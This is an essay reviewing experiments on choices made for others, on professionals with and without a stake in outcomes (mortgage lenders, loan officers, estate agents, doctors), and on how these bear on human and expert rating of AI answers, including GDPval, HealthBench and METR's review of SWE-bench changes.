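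The experiment also included an ordinary proxy choice, in which participants chose between an immediate and a delayed payment to the same stranger. This is closer to a rating, since a rater gives up no money by preferring one answer over another. At 7 days, 44% of participants were more patient for the stranger than for themselves and 34% were less patient. At 14 days, the figures were 48% and 26%. However, estimates from the fitted formula did not differ significantly between choices for oneself and choices for the stranger.

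Agranov and colleagues trust these costless answers less, partly because the priced answers better predicted responses to a question they had held back. But in that question, participants chose between money for themselves and delayed money for the stranger. Only the priced method had involved trade-offs of that sort, which gave it an advantage. The result therefore doesn't show which method would better predict a choice between two outcomes for somebody else.

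### More patience for others, and less

Tedious work does not always produce the pattern de Oliveira found. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, had 240 people in Cologne convert words into numbers with a code that changed after every word. Participants came to the laboratory in three consecutive weeks. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, for themselves and for another participant. In week 2, with the first batch due, they divided them again.

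People assigned themselves 4.9% more tasks for the earlier date when they decided in advance than when they decided on the day itself. When they assigned tasks to someone else, the difference was 1.2%. From this, Kölle and Wenner estimate a β of about 0.91 for oneself and 0.97 for others. The estimate for others is not statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no present bias.

De Oliveira's participants made all their choices on one day, so her experiment can't separate present bias from ordinary impatience. Her result still conflicts with the idea that people are less present-biased when they choose for others. If they were, they should, other things equal, schedule more of another person's work for today than they would of their own, and her participants scheduled less.

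In *Discounting for You, Me and We*, Shapiro (2010) asked 176 members of a microfinance cooperative in Ahmedabad, India, most of them women, to choose between smaller and larger payments one or four weeks apart. They chose for themselves and for a randomly chosen partner, and the cooperative later paid out one of the choices. The average weekly discount factor was 0.83, which is very impatient. It was about 2 percentage points higher for the partner than for oneself. This difference was significant in only some analyses, and it was clearest when one of the payments was immediate. Groups of four who had to agree on a choice binding them all were even more patient, by about 4 points, but their own money was also at stake.

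Two studies with imaginary money reached opposite conclusions about how social distance affects patience. In *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are* (Ziegler and Tunney, 2012), 70 British undergraduates answered 450 questions about whether a person should take a sum now or wait for $1,000. The wait ranged from seven days to five years, and the person could be the participant, a relative, their best friend or a stranger. Participants tended to be more patient the less closely related they were to the person, and they were most patient for strangers. They were about as impatient for their best friends as for themselves.

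*The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective* (O'Connell, Christakou and colleagues, 2013) reports that people were less patient when they answered as a distant acquaintance than when they answered for themselves. The 63 people in the analysis chose between a smaller sum now and £100 after one week to 18 months. They answered for themselves and as if they were two people they knew, one close and one distant. Patience was measured by the area under each person's discounting curve, which shrinks as the person discounts more steeply. This area was about 24% smaller for the distant acquaintance than for the participant. The area for the close person lay between the two, but its difference from either one was not clearly significant. People who scored higher on two empathy questionnaires discounted less steeply for the distant acquaintance, though the correlations were modest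 (0.22 and 0.31).

De Oliveira's literature review cites a 2019 study by Rong and colleagues that found no difference in patience between choices for oneself and for a stranger. She lists their 2018 study of married couples inconsistently, once among the studies that found no difference and once among those that found more patience for others.

| | What was at stake | Delay | Question to the chooser | Compared with choices for oneself |
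|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Oliveira | Dull work | 6 weeks | How much should a friend or stranger do today? | Slightly less patient, mainly for strangers |
| Agranov and colleagues, priced | Money | 7 or 14 days | What is the stranger's payment worth in your own money? | No consistent difference in the direct comparison, less patient in the fitted formula |
| Agranov and colleagues, costless | Money | 7 or 14 days | Which payment should the stranger get? | More patient in the direct comparison, no difference in the fitted formula |
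| Kölle and Wenner | Dull work | 1 week | How many tasks should the other person do first? | Less present bias |
| Shapiro | Money | 1 or 4 weeks | Which payment should your partner get? | Slightly more patient, not always significantly |
| Ziegler and Tunney | Imaginary money | 7 days to 5 years | What should this person do? | More patient, especially for strangers |
| O'Connell and colleagues | Imaginary money | 1 week to 18 months | What would this person choose? | Less patient, especially for distant people |

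### Why the studies disagree

De Oliveira suspects that people think about effort differently from money, and an online survey gives her some evidence. Over 92% of respondents matched the words "patient" and "impatient" to the expected choices about money. They didn't apply those words consistently to choices about putting off a task, for which "procrastination" and "responsible" seemed to fit better. Her point is reasonable, and it may explain why participants' descriptions of their own patience predicted so little. But it doesn't explain why the studies' results differ. Kölle and Wenner used effort and found less present bias for others, while O'Connell and colleagues used money and found steeper discounting.

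Social distance alone doesn't reliably predict how patient people will be either. According to O'Connell and colleagues, we value a later reward by imagining how the recipient will feel, which is harder with somebody we hardly know, so distance should make us less patient. Ziegler and Tunney start from the idea that immediate rewards tempt us emotionally. We don't feel a stranger's temptation, so distance should make us more patient. Each study's results matched its prediction. De Oliveira's results fit the first account somewhat better, but the difference she found between friends and strangers is too uncertain to decide between the two.

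The conflict more likely comes from the difference in the questions. O'Connell and colleagues told participants to take the other person's perspective and imagine how that person would respond. Ziegler and Tunney asked what the person *should* do, which prompts advice, and sensible advice about money is often to wait. O'Connell and colleagues themselves suggest this explanation.

Ziegler and Tunney also used "should" when the participant was the recipient, so the word alone can't explain why answers for strangers differed from answers for oneself. The word would have to affect answers for strangers more. That is possible, since people may make allowances for a best friend's habits that they wouldn't make for a stranger's. Neither study varied only the wording, so this remains a guess.

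Information about the recipient can change choices. In *Social motives vs social influence* (Rodriguez-Lara and Ponti, 2017), 624 students in Valencia chose between €100 today and a larger sum 1 to 180 days later. The researchers then paired the students, and one member of each pair chose again, in most versions for both members. Choosers who had seen their partner's earlier decisions made choices closer to those decisions. This happened to some extent even when the new choices affected only the chooser, so part of the effect was imitation. But in the fitted model, the weight on the partner's preferences was clearly significant only when choosers knew those preferences and were deciding for the pair.

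The chooser's own money was involved, so these were not pure proxy choices. Still, a record of what somebody chose is probably more useful than their description of themselves as "somewhat patient". Mistaken beliefs about the recipient could also explain some of the disagreement between studies, if people underestimate the recipient's patience in one setting and overestimate it in another. De Oliveira cites work by Fedyk that complicates her own account. Fedyk found that people expect others to be more present-biased than themselves, but that they predict others' present bias more accurately than their own.

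The last explanation is that some people choose at random when somebody else gets the consequences. Besides adding noise, random answers pull the average towards the middle of the scale, which can look like a real difference in patience. In de Oliveira's first version, people gave themselves about 45 minutes of work today on average over the ten rates, while random answers would average 30. If one in seven choices for other people were random and the rest matched people's choices for themselves, the average for others would be about 2.1 minutes lower, which is the whole gap she reports.

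Her data show that choosers were not answering at random throughout. They gave other people more work today when postponing it meant a larger amount of work later, as they did for themselves, and only three of the 220 left every choice for the other person at the default setting. Occasional random answers are harder to rule out. If they were equally common at every rate, the gap should be widest at a rate of 4, where people's choices for themselves were furthest from 30 minutes. She found no significant gap there, but the sensible choice is obvious at that rate, so even a bored participant might have made it.

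Agranov and colleagues' data give another reason not to assume that people's choices will reveal indifference. In the questions about delay, they classed 31 participants (12%) as selfish because they repeatedly preferred any chance of money for themselves to money for the stranger. On the costless question with a 7-day delay, 33% of the selfish group were less patient for themselves, 37% were equally patient and 30% were less patient for the stranger. The rest of the sample also spread across all three categories, though fewer of them were equally patient. The selfish group is too small to conclude much more than that its members could not be identified from their costless choices.

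### From proxy choices to ratings

All these participants saw on screen how many minutes the other person would work in six weeks, or how many rupees would arrive and when. The rater comparing two discount functions, by contrast, has to work out that there will be a problem at all, and then guess how bad it will be. The experiments therefore apply only to a rater who already knows about the duplicated routine. They provide no evidence about foresight, and raters could miss nearly every deferred cost even if any of the experiments had a null result.

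Impatience on a stranger's behalf looks like a weak explanation for picking A when the rater knows about the flaw. In the shop example, such a rater, with a full stake and no private reward for picking A, chooses it only if their β is below about 0.28. Kölle and Wenner estimate a β of 0.97 for choices on another's behalf. Even in de Oliveira's study, which found less patience for others, people scheduled most of the strangers' work for today.

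Agranov and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95 a day describes small payments over a fortnight. The shop's pricing trouble is many months away, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to it, even though it might seem to point the other way. At their figure for people's own money, 0.98 a day, $1,000 in a year's time would be worth about 63 cents today, and people who discounted like that would never save for anything.

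The job offer is more like these experiments than the duplicated function is, because the same person gets both the early relief and the later loss, just as de Oliveira's stranger does both portions of the copying. With the duplicated function, a rater can favor the programmer over the maintainer without being impatient on behalf of either.

Kölle and Wenner studied a choice closer to the rater's decision about whether to check for a flaw. In one set of choices, participants divided tasks between themselves in week 2 and another person in week 3, so doing more work now would spare the other person work later. Across all the choices between their own work and another person's, the researchers found no evidence that present bias made people less generous. That is mildly encouraging, but the participants could see exactly how much work they were sparing the other person, whereas a rater who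 spends ten minutes searching the shop's code will usually find nothing.

The effect of the question's wording is the finding most worth testing on raters. A rater asked which function the programmer would prefer has good reason to pick A, which is easy to read and works today, while a rater asked which function the programmer should use has more reason to wonder whether the shop already has one. Rating instructions often leave unclear which question raters should answer, as InstructGPT's did. A developer could ask half of its raters one question and half the other, using the same pairs of answers, and compare their choices.

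## Professionals who do and do not carry the later loss

Most people in the proxy-choice experiments had no special expertise and little information to gather. Lenders, real estate agents and doctors judge uncertain outcomes for a living. Sometimes they bear the result themselves, and sometimes it falls on an investor, a client or a patient. Comparing the two situations within one profession holds expertise roughly constant, so a difference in judgment is more likely to come from who bears the result.

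### Lenders who can sell the loan

A lender who keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying, while a lender who sells it passes much of that risk to the buyer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold more and more of their riskier mortgages through securitization, which bundles loans into securities that investors can trade. The share of subprime lending that was securitized rose from less than 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

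Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, asked whether lenders examined borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. They used a credit-score rule of thumb, because a direct comparison of sold and unsold loans could have reflected other differences between the borrowers. They argued that investors were wary of borrowers who scored below 620 on FICO, the standard American credit score. Someone at 621 is almost exactly as good a risk as someone at 619, but a loan to the first person should be easier to sell.

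The data covered more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little paperwork about the borrower's finances, lenders sold more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff performed worse, although they should have performed very slightly better. On average, about 5% of loans defaulted within two years, and the rate just above the cutoff was 10–25% higher, or roughly 5 to 12 extra defaults per thousand loans.

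Keys and colleagues attribute this to effort. A lender can easily pass a credit score on to an investor, but it has to find out whether the borrower's income is likely to last, and the investor can't see whether it tried. Default records alone don't rule out that lenders found the problem and lent anyway, but loans with full paperwork give some evidence against this. Lenders sold twice as many of those loans above a similar cutoff at 600 as below it, with no significant difference in defaults. If lenders had been knowingly passing on bad loans, they could have done so with these loans too.

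The study's main weakness is that its primary dataset contained only loans that lenders had sold. It could show that the number of sold loans jumped at a credit score of 620, but not that a lender was more likely to sell any given loan. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, argue that the cutoff came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. In the 1990s the companies required lenders to use credit score cutoffs when deciding how closely to examine an applicant, and lenders' software spread the practice. Applicants just above 620 would then get less scrutiny even from a lender who meant to keep the loan.

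Bubb and Kaufman checked this with data that included unsold loans. Defaults jumped at credit scores of 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not. If lenders were no more likely to sell a loan at 621 than at 619, they had the same stake in loans on both sides of the cutoff, so that stake can't explain the extra defaults.

Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out an explanation of this kind by looking at New Jersey and Georgia, where laws against predatory lending made some loans harder to sell for a time. The difference at 620 shrank while the states enforced the laws and came back after repeal. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed defaults whatever lenders planned to do with the loans. They also found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold. They further object that how much paperwork a lender asks for is part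 of screening, so sorting loans by paperwork can distort the comparison, which weakens the argument from full paperwork.

Keys and colleagues answered that their critics had hidden the jump by mixing two markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman found that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, and that lenders still used the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had closed. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) then used data on both sold and bank-held loans and again found an effect in subprime loans with little paperwork. The effect depended on how often such loans were sold and how long the sale took. The time to sale plausibly matters because the lender bears any default that happens before the sale.

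The 620 cutoff therefore looks like poor evidence that a smaller stake makes lenders careless, though the claim may well be true. Bubb and Kaufman draw nearly the opposite lesson from it, that large buyers could partly control how lenders screened by giving them rules and checking up on them. Some contracts also made lenders buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale, which gave them a stake in defaults in the first few months but not in a default five years later.

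After the crisis, Congress required companies that securitize mortgages, or the original lenders, to keep 5% of the risk. The paid rater in the shop example also had a 5% stake and found it too small to justify checking the code. But 5% of a large mortgage is much more money, so it could be enough to justify a lender's phone call to the borrower's employer.

### Loan officers under different pay

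An experiment avoids the dispute over cutoffs, because the researcher decides which stake each person gets. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had commercial bank loan officers assess loans to small businesses in an emerging market under different pay schemes. One scheme paid officers for every loan they approved. Another paid for approvals only if the loan performed. The strongest scheme rewarded good loans and penalized defaults.

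Cole and colleagues found that officers under the strongest scheme put more effort into screening and made more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when officers received the money later (deferred compensation) or when their potential losses were capped (limited liability), both of which are common features of bank pay.

To see why the cap matters, suppose an officer thinks a borrower has a 70% chance of repaying. If the officer earns $1 for a repaid loan and loses nothing for a default, approval is worth 70 cents on average, so the officer approves. A $3 penalty for a default lowers that to minus 20 cents, so the officer refuses. But if the bank can't take back more than $1, approval is worth 40 cents, and the officer approves again. An officer who shares only in the gains has good reason to approve doubtful loans, and a single σ for both gains and losses would not capture this.

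Delaying pay probably weakens officers' incentive to screen carefully, since they do the work now but get the money later. They may be impatient or doubt that the money will ever arrive, and either would be a problem for a plan to pay AI raters months after they rate.

Most unexpectedly, the officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive pay than under pay for performance, even though they were trained professionals, many with years of experience. In the model of the shop's rater, the stake and the estimated chance of trouble were separate numbers, but here pay seems to have changed the estimate as well. Perhaps officers who looked less hard found fewer problems, or perhaps they came to believe what suited them. An AI developer who asked raters how likely an answer was to cause trouble therefore could not assume that their replies were independent of how it paid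 them.

The experiment's main weakness here is that paying for approvals both removes a stake and adds a private reward for saying yes. A rater paid by the hour or by the comparison gets no such bonus for picking one answer over another, so the difference between the approval scheme and the strongest scheme probably exaggerates how much a missing stake would affect ratings.

Cole and colleagues also found that officers' personalities and concern for their careers affected how they screened, but their response to money did not vary with traits such as optimism, overconfidence or dislike of risk. A bank that hired only cautious people might get more careful screening, but a bad pay scheme would probably still affect their work.

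### Real estate agents selling their own houses

Real estate agents earn a commission, so they have a stake in the price of a house, but it is a small one. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared the houses that agents sold for clients with the houses they sold for themselves. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, the data covered 98,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, and agents owned about 3,300 of the homes. After adjusting for location, features and condition, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

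The selling agent usually keeps 1.5% of the price, after giving the firm about half of a 3% fee. If a house would otherwise sell for $300,000, selling it for 3.7% more earns the owner $11,100 but the agent only about $167, even though the agent has to do the extra week and a half of phone calls and viewings. When agents sell their own houses, the same work earns them the full $11,100.

Levitt and Syverson argue that agents know more than their clients and have an incentive to persuade them to sell too cheaply and too quickly. This explanation doesn't require agents to misjudge the market. The longer wait suggests that agents selling their own homes turn down bids they would tell a client to take. They may also put in more effort, but the price and the number of days can't show how much of the difference comes from effort and how much from being choosier about offers.

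The comparison is less clean than an experiment because nobody assigned the houses at random. Agents may buy homes with good points that listings don't mention, or look after them better in the months before a sale. Agents may also find it easier to wait. A family that has already bought its next house might happily give up 3.7% to be finished by the end of the month, in which case a quick sale was good advice. Ten days is also a short delay, and the client finds out the selling price straight away, though never the price that a more patient agent would have got.

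AI users have a similar gap in knowledge. The programmer who receives the duplicated discount function doesn't see what a better-trained assistant would have written, so even if they are unhappy with the result, they may not know that the rating caused the problem.

### Doctors as patients and as advisers

So far, the professionals with more at stake seem to have done better work, though there are doubts about the lenders. A study of physicians complicates this. *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher, 2011) surveyed American primary care doctors and gave each doctor one of two invented cases. It randomly assigned some doctors to imagine being the patient and others to recommend a treatment to one.

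In the first case, a patient with colon cancer could have either of two operations, and The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients* gives the odds for each. Both operations cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died within two years. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication, which could be a colostomy, chronic diarrhea, a wound infection or an intermittent blockage of the bowel. The second case involved a new strain of bird flu that killed 10% of those infected. A treatment halved that risk but itself killed 1% of patients and permanently paralyzed 4%.

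| | Doctors | Chose the option with more deaths for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 242 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Bird flu | 698 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

In both cases the option with fewer deaths left about four more people in a hundred alive but with a complication or disability. Doctors were more willing to recommend that option to patients than to choose it for themselves. They were given all the odds and had nothing to look up, so the difference is unlikely to come from effort. Imagining themselves as the patient seems to have made them give more weight to the complications or less to the extra chance of survival.

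Patients often ask what the doctor would do, presumably because they think the doctor's own choice is the more honest guide. *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* (Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2006) gives a reason to doubt that. In a pilot, 90% of people said that living with each of the study's four complications was better than dying of colon cancer. For those people, the operation with fewer deaths is better, since it only replaces some deaths with complications. Yet when 87 people, recruited mostly in a hospital cafeteria and a university office building, were given the choice, 44 picked the operation with more deaths.

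Nearly all of those who explained why they chose the operation with more deaths said they wanted to avoid complications. Some added that the difference between a 16% and a 20% chance of death was too small to matter. When Amsterlaw and colleagues combined the four complications into one line, 40% still chose the operation with more deaths, and when they gave that operation a few complications too, 51% did. In another version, people first said whether they would prefer each complication to death, and 49% still chose the operation with more deaths.

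A person who imagines the consequences falling on them can therefore choose against their own stated preferences. The fear of a colostomy is more vivid than a gain of four percentage points in survival. Doctors advising somebody else accepted the lower chance of survival less often, so their recommendations were on average better than their own choices for a patient who would rather live with a complication than die, but worse for one who dreads a colostomy more than death. According to The Hospitalist, Ubel and colleagues accept that the best choice in both cases is debatable.

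Even if the doctor's own choice is perfectly consistent, a full stake makes the doctor care only about what happens to the doctor. It gives no information about how much this patient minds a colostomy, what savings they have or who depends on them. Such differences hardly matter in a house sale, because nearly everybody wants a higher price, but they matter a great deal with the job offer. A rater who had once lost a job at a young company would have strong feelings about the warm yes, and those feelings could mislead a user with two years of savings and no children.

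The study's main weakness is that no doctor carried any loss. Doctors choosing "for themselves" only imagined having the disease, and people who really have cancer may choose differently. The sample is also incomplete. Khan (2011), in *When the doctor is a patient*, reports a 48.4% response rate for the cancer case, and if all 1,600 doctors approached about the flu received the survey, about 44% of them are in the results. Fear of blame might also push doctors to recommend the option with fewer deaths, since a complication is easier to defend to a family than a death. In that case, doctors would have a stake of their own in the advice they give.

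Other work suggests the shift is real but modest. The meta-analysis *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* pooled 11 medical comparisons and found that people took less risk for others than for themselves. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.2 after correcting for studies that may never have been published. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?*, surgeons recommended surgery to patients in 44.2% of decisions and chose it for themselves in 38.5%. They also felt slightly more confident when deciding for themselves.

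In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, a study outside medicine, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017) asked people to choose between a sure sum and a gamble. Choices for a stranger came closer to expected value, the average payoff over many repetitions, than choices for oneself or a friend. The researchers attribute this to distance, since people feel a stranger's wins and losses less strongly. Ziegler and Tunney made much the same argument about patience. But expected value isn't always the right standard. With a large enough raise, the job at the young company could have the higher expected income and still be a bad idea for someone who can't survive three months without pay.

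The four main studies differ in what having more at stake meant, and this affects how far each applies to raters.

| | Smaller stake | Larger stake | What seems to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and colleagues | A loan that should be easy to sell | A loan the lender is more likely to keep | Effort, if the stake really differs |
| Cole and colleagues | Pay for each approved loan | Pay for good loans, penalties for defaults | Effort and the estimate of risk |
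| Levitt and Syverson | 1.5% of the price of a client's house | The proceeds of the agent's own house | The standard for accepting an offer, perhaps effort |
| Ubel and colleagues | Advising an imaginary patient | Imagining being the patient | Attitude to risk |

A stake seems most useful when everyone agrees on what a good outcome is and someone has to work to achieve it. The duplicated discount function fits that description fairly well, because neither the programmer nor the maintainer wants customers to see two prices. The job offer fits only partly, because a stake might make a rater ask about the company's money but can't settle how much risk the user should take.

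### Experts hired to grade AI work

Developers who want better judgments of AI work usually hire people who know the field. OpenAI did this for GDPval, which it built to test models on realistic office work, and the graders are still raters in the sense used here. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The people who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI recruited additional experts from the same occupations to grade the results on a subset of 220 tasks.

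A grader saw the request, any reference files and two or more finished pieces of work, without labels showing which came from a person and which from an AI model. The grader ranked them and wrote a detailed justification. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Grok, one of the models, occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the first one on a new task took 109 minutes. The raters of chatbot answers described earlier took between a few seconds and seven minutes.

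Despite this care, the experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between graders, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders who tossed coins and never declared a tie would score 50%. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because graders also considered style and layout, and professionals can differ on these without either being wrong.

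The experts mostly gave reasons based on what they could see in the work. Models lost because they ignored instructions, miscalculated or produced badly formatted files. GPT-5, then OpenAI's strongest model, lost mainly over formatting. A long prompt that told it to check its pages for cut-off text and odd characters, among other things, raised its win rate by five percentage points. These are real improvements that a client would notice too, but they are little evidence of whether a contract will hold up in a dispute or a forecast will prove wrong by the end of the year.

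GDPval came closest to measuring deferred costs in a follow-up on the comparisons GPT-5 lost to human experts. OpenAI asked other experts how bad each losing piece of work was, and one category was work that would be catastrophic if used, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. About 3% of ratings were "catastrophic" and roughly another 26% were "bad". In 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

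These ratings require foresight, which an experienced nurse can surely supply better than someone outside the profession. But the experts were only predicting harm, and nobody used the work to see whether they were right. They also rated only work that had already lost to the human version, so a polished report with a hidden error could have won and never been assessed for what it might lead to. The same paper estimates how much time and money the models could save, but acknowledges that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

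The paper describes no follow-up after the grading. A grader who preferred a flawed budget would not have to explain it to a board six months later, as the accountant who commissioned it would. Many graders no doubt took pride in their judgment, and some may have cared a lot about clients they would never meet, which counts as a stake. But the design did nothing to create that concern, so it depended on whom OpenAI happened to hire.

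HealthBench, another OpenAI test, uses experts differently. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that the test contains 5,000 health conversations and involved 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should include or avoid, and each model's answers are scored against them. A physician who knows what goes wrong later can write it into a rubric once and have it applied to every answer to that conversation, whereas someone comparing two answers has to remember it each time.

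Rubrics can also reward an answer for asking for missing information. According to the survey, models were still unreliable in emergencies and didn't always ask for information they needed. The second answer in the job-offer case did ask, and the rater marked it down for not giving a straight reply. A rubric written by someone who had seen such moves go wrong might have reversed that rating. It would still depend on what its author could predict, because HealthBench scores don't include patients' later health.

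Neither test can show how much foresight the experts added, since that would require comparing them with ordinary raters on answers whose results somebody later observed. They probably added some. An expert may recognize a flaw without looking for it, or know which file to open, which makes checking easier. When checking is still laborious, knowledge alone may not be enough, as with the paid rater in the shop example, who judged the odds of a flaw correctly but still skipped the check.

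OpenAI addressed part of this problem by giving its graders time and requiring them to explain their rankings. The graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, which shows that a developer can pay for substantial effort from people who have no stake in the result. That effort may still focus mostly on mistakes that a supervisor can see when reading the explanation.

The loan officers in Cole and colleagues' study were also experts, but their pay still affected how risky the same loans looked to them. A developer that hires experienced professionals and then rewards them for speed may likewise lose some of the foresight it hired them for.

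## Code judged by experts and by the people who maintain it

GDPval's graders knew their professions, but none of them had to use the work they graded. Most established software projects, however, have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and then have to keep the code working. If having to maintain the code improves judgment, maintainers should catch problems in AI-written code that other reviewers miss. They seem to be strict, but they also know their code far better than an outsider does, which could explain the strictness just as well.

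### Technical debt in the shop's code

Programmers call the deferred cost of a shortcut technical debt, a comparison with borrowing that Ward Cunningham drew in 1992. A shortcut produces working code sooner, and the interest is the extra work required whenever somebody has to change that code. The usual definition, which Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) quote in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, covers design choices that are convenient now but make future changes more expensive or impossible. Clumsy code that nobody ever needs to change therefore causes very little extra work. For example, if a shop never changes its discount rule, a second copy of the discount routine does no harm.

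A reviewer usually sees only the lines that a change adds and removes. If answer A, the new discount function, had several other faults, they would appear in different places.

| Fault in answer A | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| It gives a negative price when the discount is larger than the order | In the new function, or in a good test |
| Its variable names are meaningless | In the new function |
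| The shop already has a discount routine | In the rest of the code, if the reviewer searches |
| The two routines round half a cent differently | Only with both routines side by side |
| Next year's rule will depend on the customer's country, which the function never receives | When the rule changes |

General expertise is enough to spot the negative price and the bad names. An experienced programmer might also guess that an online shop already calculates discounts somewhere, and look for that code. But they wouldn't know from programming skill alone that the owner has been talking about selling abroad. Somebody who has worked at the shop for years may know that, and may remember why the old routine rounds the way it does.

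Experts can also see debt where there isn't any. A contractor may insist on merging two similar routines, one for trade discounts and one for retail, that a shop keeps separate because it changes the discounts at different times. Merging them would make later changes harder, which is the problem the contractor meant to prevent.

### How much later saving developers ask for

Becker and colleagues studied how developers weigh work now against savings later by asking 33 developers at two Greek software companies to imagine managing a project that was a week ahead of schedule. The developers could spend five days either on a feature planned for the next stage or on adding a new software library. The library had no immediate benefit but had a 60% chance of saving some days of work over the course of the project. Each developer wrote down the smallest saving that would make them choose the library,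 for projects lasting one, two, three, four, five and ten years.

A saving of 8.3 days breaks even on average, because 60% of 8.3 is 5. The answers ranged from 1 day to 80, and most developers asked for more when the project was longer. Becker and colleagues turned the answers into annual discount rates with the formula

rate = ln(F / P) / t

where P is the saving a developer wanted in a one-year project, F is the saving they wanted in a longer one, and t is the difference in years. Someone who wants 10 days for a one-year project and 20 for a two-year project has a rate of ln(2), or 0.69. The median rate was about 0.7 for two-year projects and had fallen to roughly 0.4 for five-year ones. Rates that fall as the delay grows are familiar from studies of money.

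These developers may not have been impatient, though. The library's savings came "over the duration of the project", so they could start in the first month of even a ten-year project. One developer explained that every year the library had to make up for both the five days spent on it and the five days taken from the feature. That developer would ask for savings of 10 days in a one-year project, 20 in a two-year project and 50 in a five-year project. From these answers, the formula gives rates of 0.69 and 0.40, which almost exactly match the medians.

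A developer can ask for a fixed saving per year without caring any less about next year than about this one. It may be a poor rule of thumb, since adding the library takes five days however long the project lasts. Becker and colleagues suggest that one developer with an odd set of answers may have understood the savings as recurring. If many of the others did too, we can learn little about patience from the study's main result.

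Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, repeated the questionnaire with 129 people in six countries, mostly professionals, with 13 students. Answers ranged from 1 to 700 days. The typical respondent again wanted more from a longer project, though the median rates appear to have been lower than in Greece.

In the replication, respondents who had been responsible for more kinds of work discounted less. They ticked the kinds they had done from a list of seven, which included architecture, testing, maintenance and project management. Years of experience, age, formal training and how flexibly the team worked made no clear difference. Fagerholm and colleagues speculate that people who have held several roles find it easier to imagine distant outcomes and other people's positions, which would be useful in a rater.

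People with broad and narrow experience may simply have read the blank differently, one group as a total saving and the other as a yearly amount. To score each respondent, the researchers divided the one-year answer by each of the longer-term answers, plotted the results and measured the area under the line. Someone who asks for the same total saving however long the project lasts scores 9, while someone who asks for the same saving per year scores 2.43. The median was 9 among people with broad experience and 2.46 among those with narrow experience. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers tested five background factors, and a p-value of 0.021 for one of them would not be significant after a simple correction for testing five.

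The Shape of Code's *How much is a 1-hour investment today worth a year from now?* (2019) raises other doubts about the method from the Greek data. Some developers gave the same answer for every project length, and several asked for less when the project was longer. They may have been tired or thought the length didn't matter, and because the questionnaire was online, no experimenter could clarify it. Both exponential and hyperbolic curves could be fitted to the answers, but according to the post, the answers varied too much to give either curve much weight. If identical answers sometimes come from people who have stopped thinking, a score of 9 isn't good evidence of patience.

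None of the respondents stood to lose anything by their answers. They only imagined being the manager, nobody held them to what they said, and the days saved would go to the project, not necessarily to them. Even a real manager might expect to leave long before a ten-year project ended. Fagerholm and colleagues accept that staff turnover and job rotation can make it reasonable to discount later savings. A developer who expects to leave next year has a smaller stake in those savings, however patient they are, and the questionnaire answers don't show whether someone discounted them out of impatience or because they expected to leave. Maintainers also change jobs, so they too may have little stake in later savings.

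### Maintainers' verdicts on AI-written changes

In open-source software, anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for something better. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for AI models, collects 500 problems that such projects have already solved. A model writes its own solution to each problem, which passes if it satisfies automated tests.

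For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that measures the capabilities of AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. The changes came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for more work, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

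The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this rate as the ceiling and divides the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% acceptance gets a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on a little over half of the problems, while the maintainers would have merged its change on fewer than a quarter. They accepted about four in ten of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

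The ceiling rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the adjusted gap would be around 16 points. METR found a similar gap when it counted every change that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

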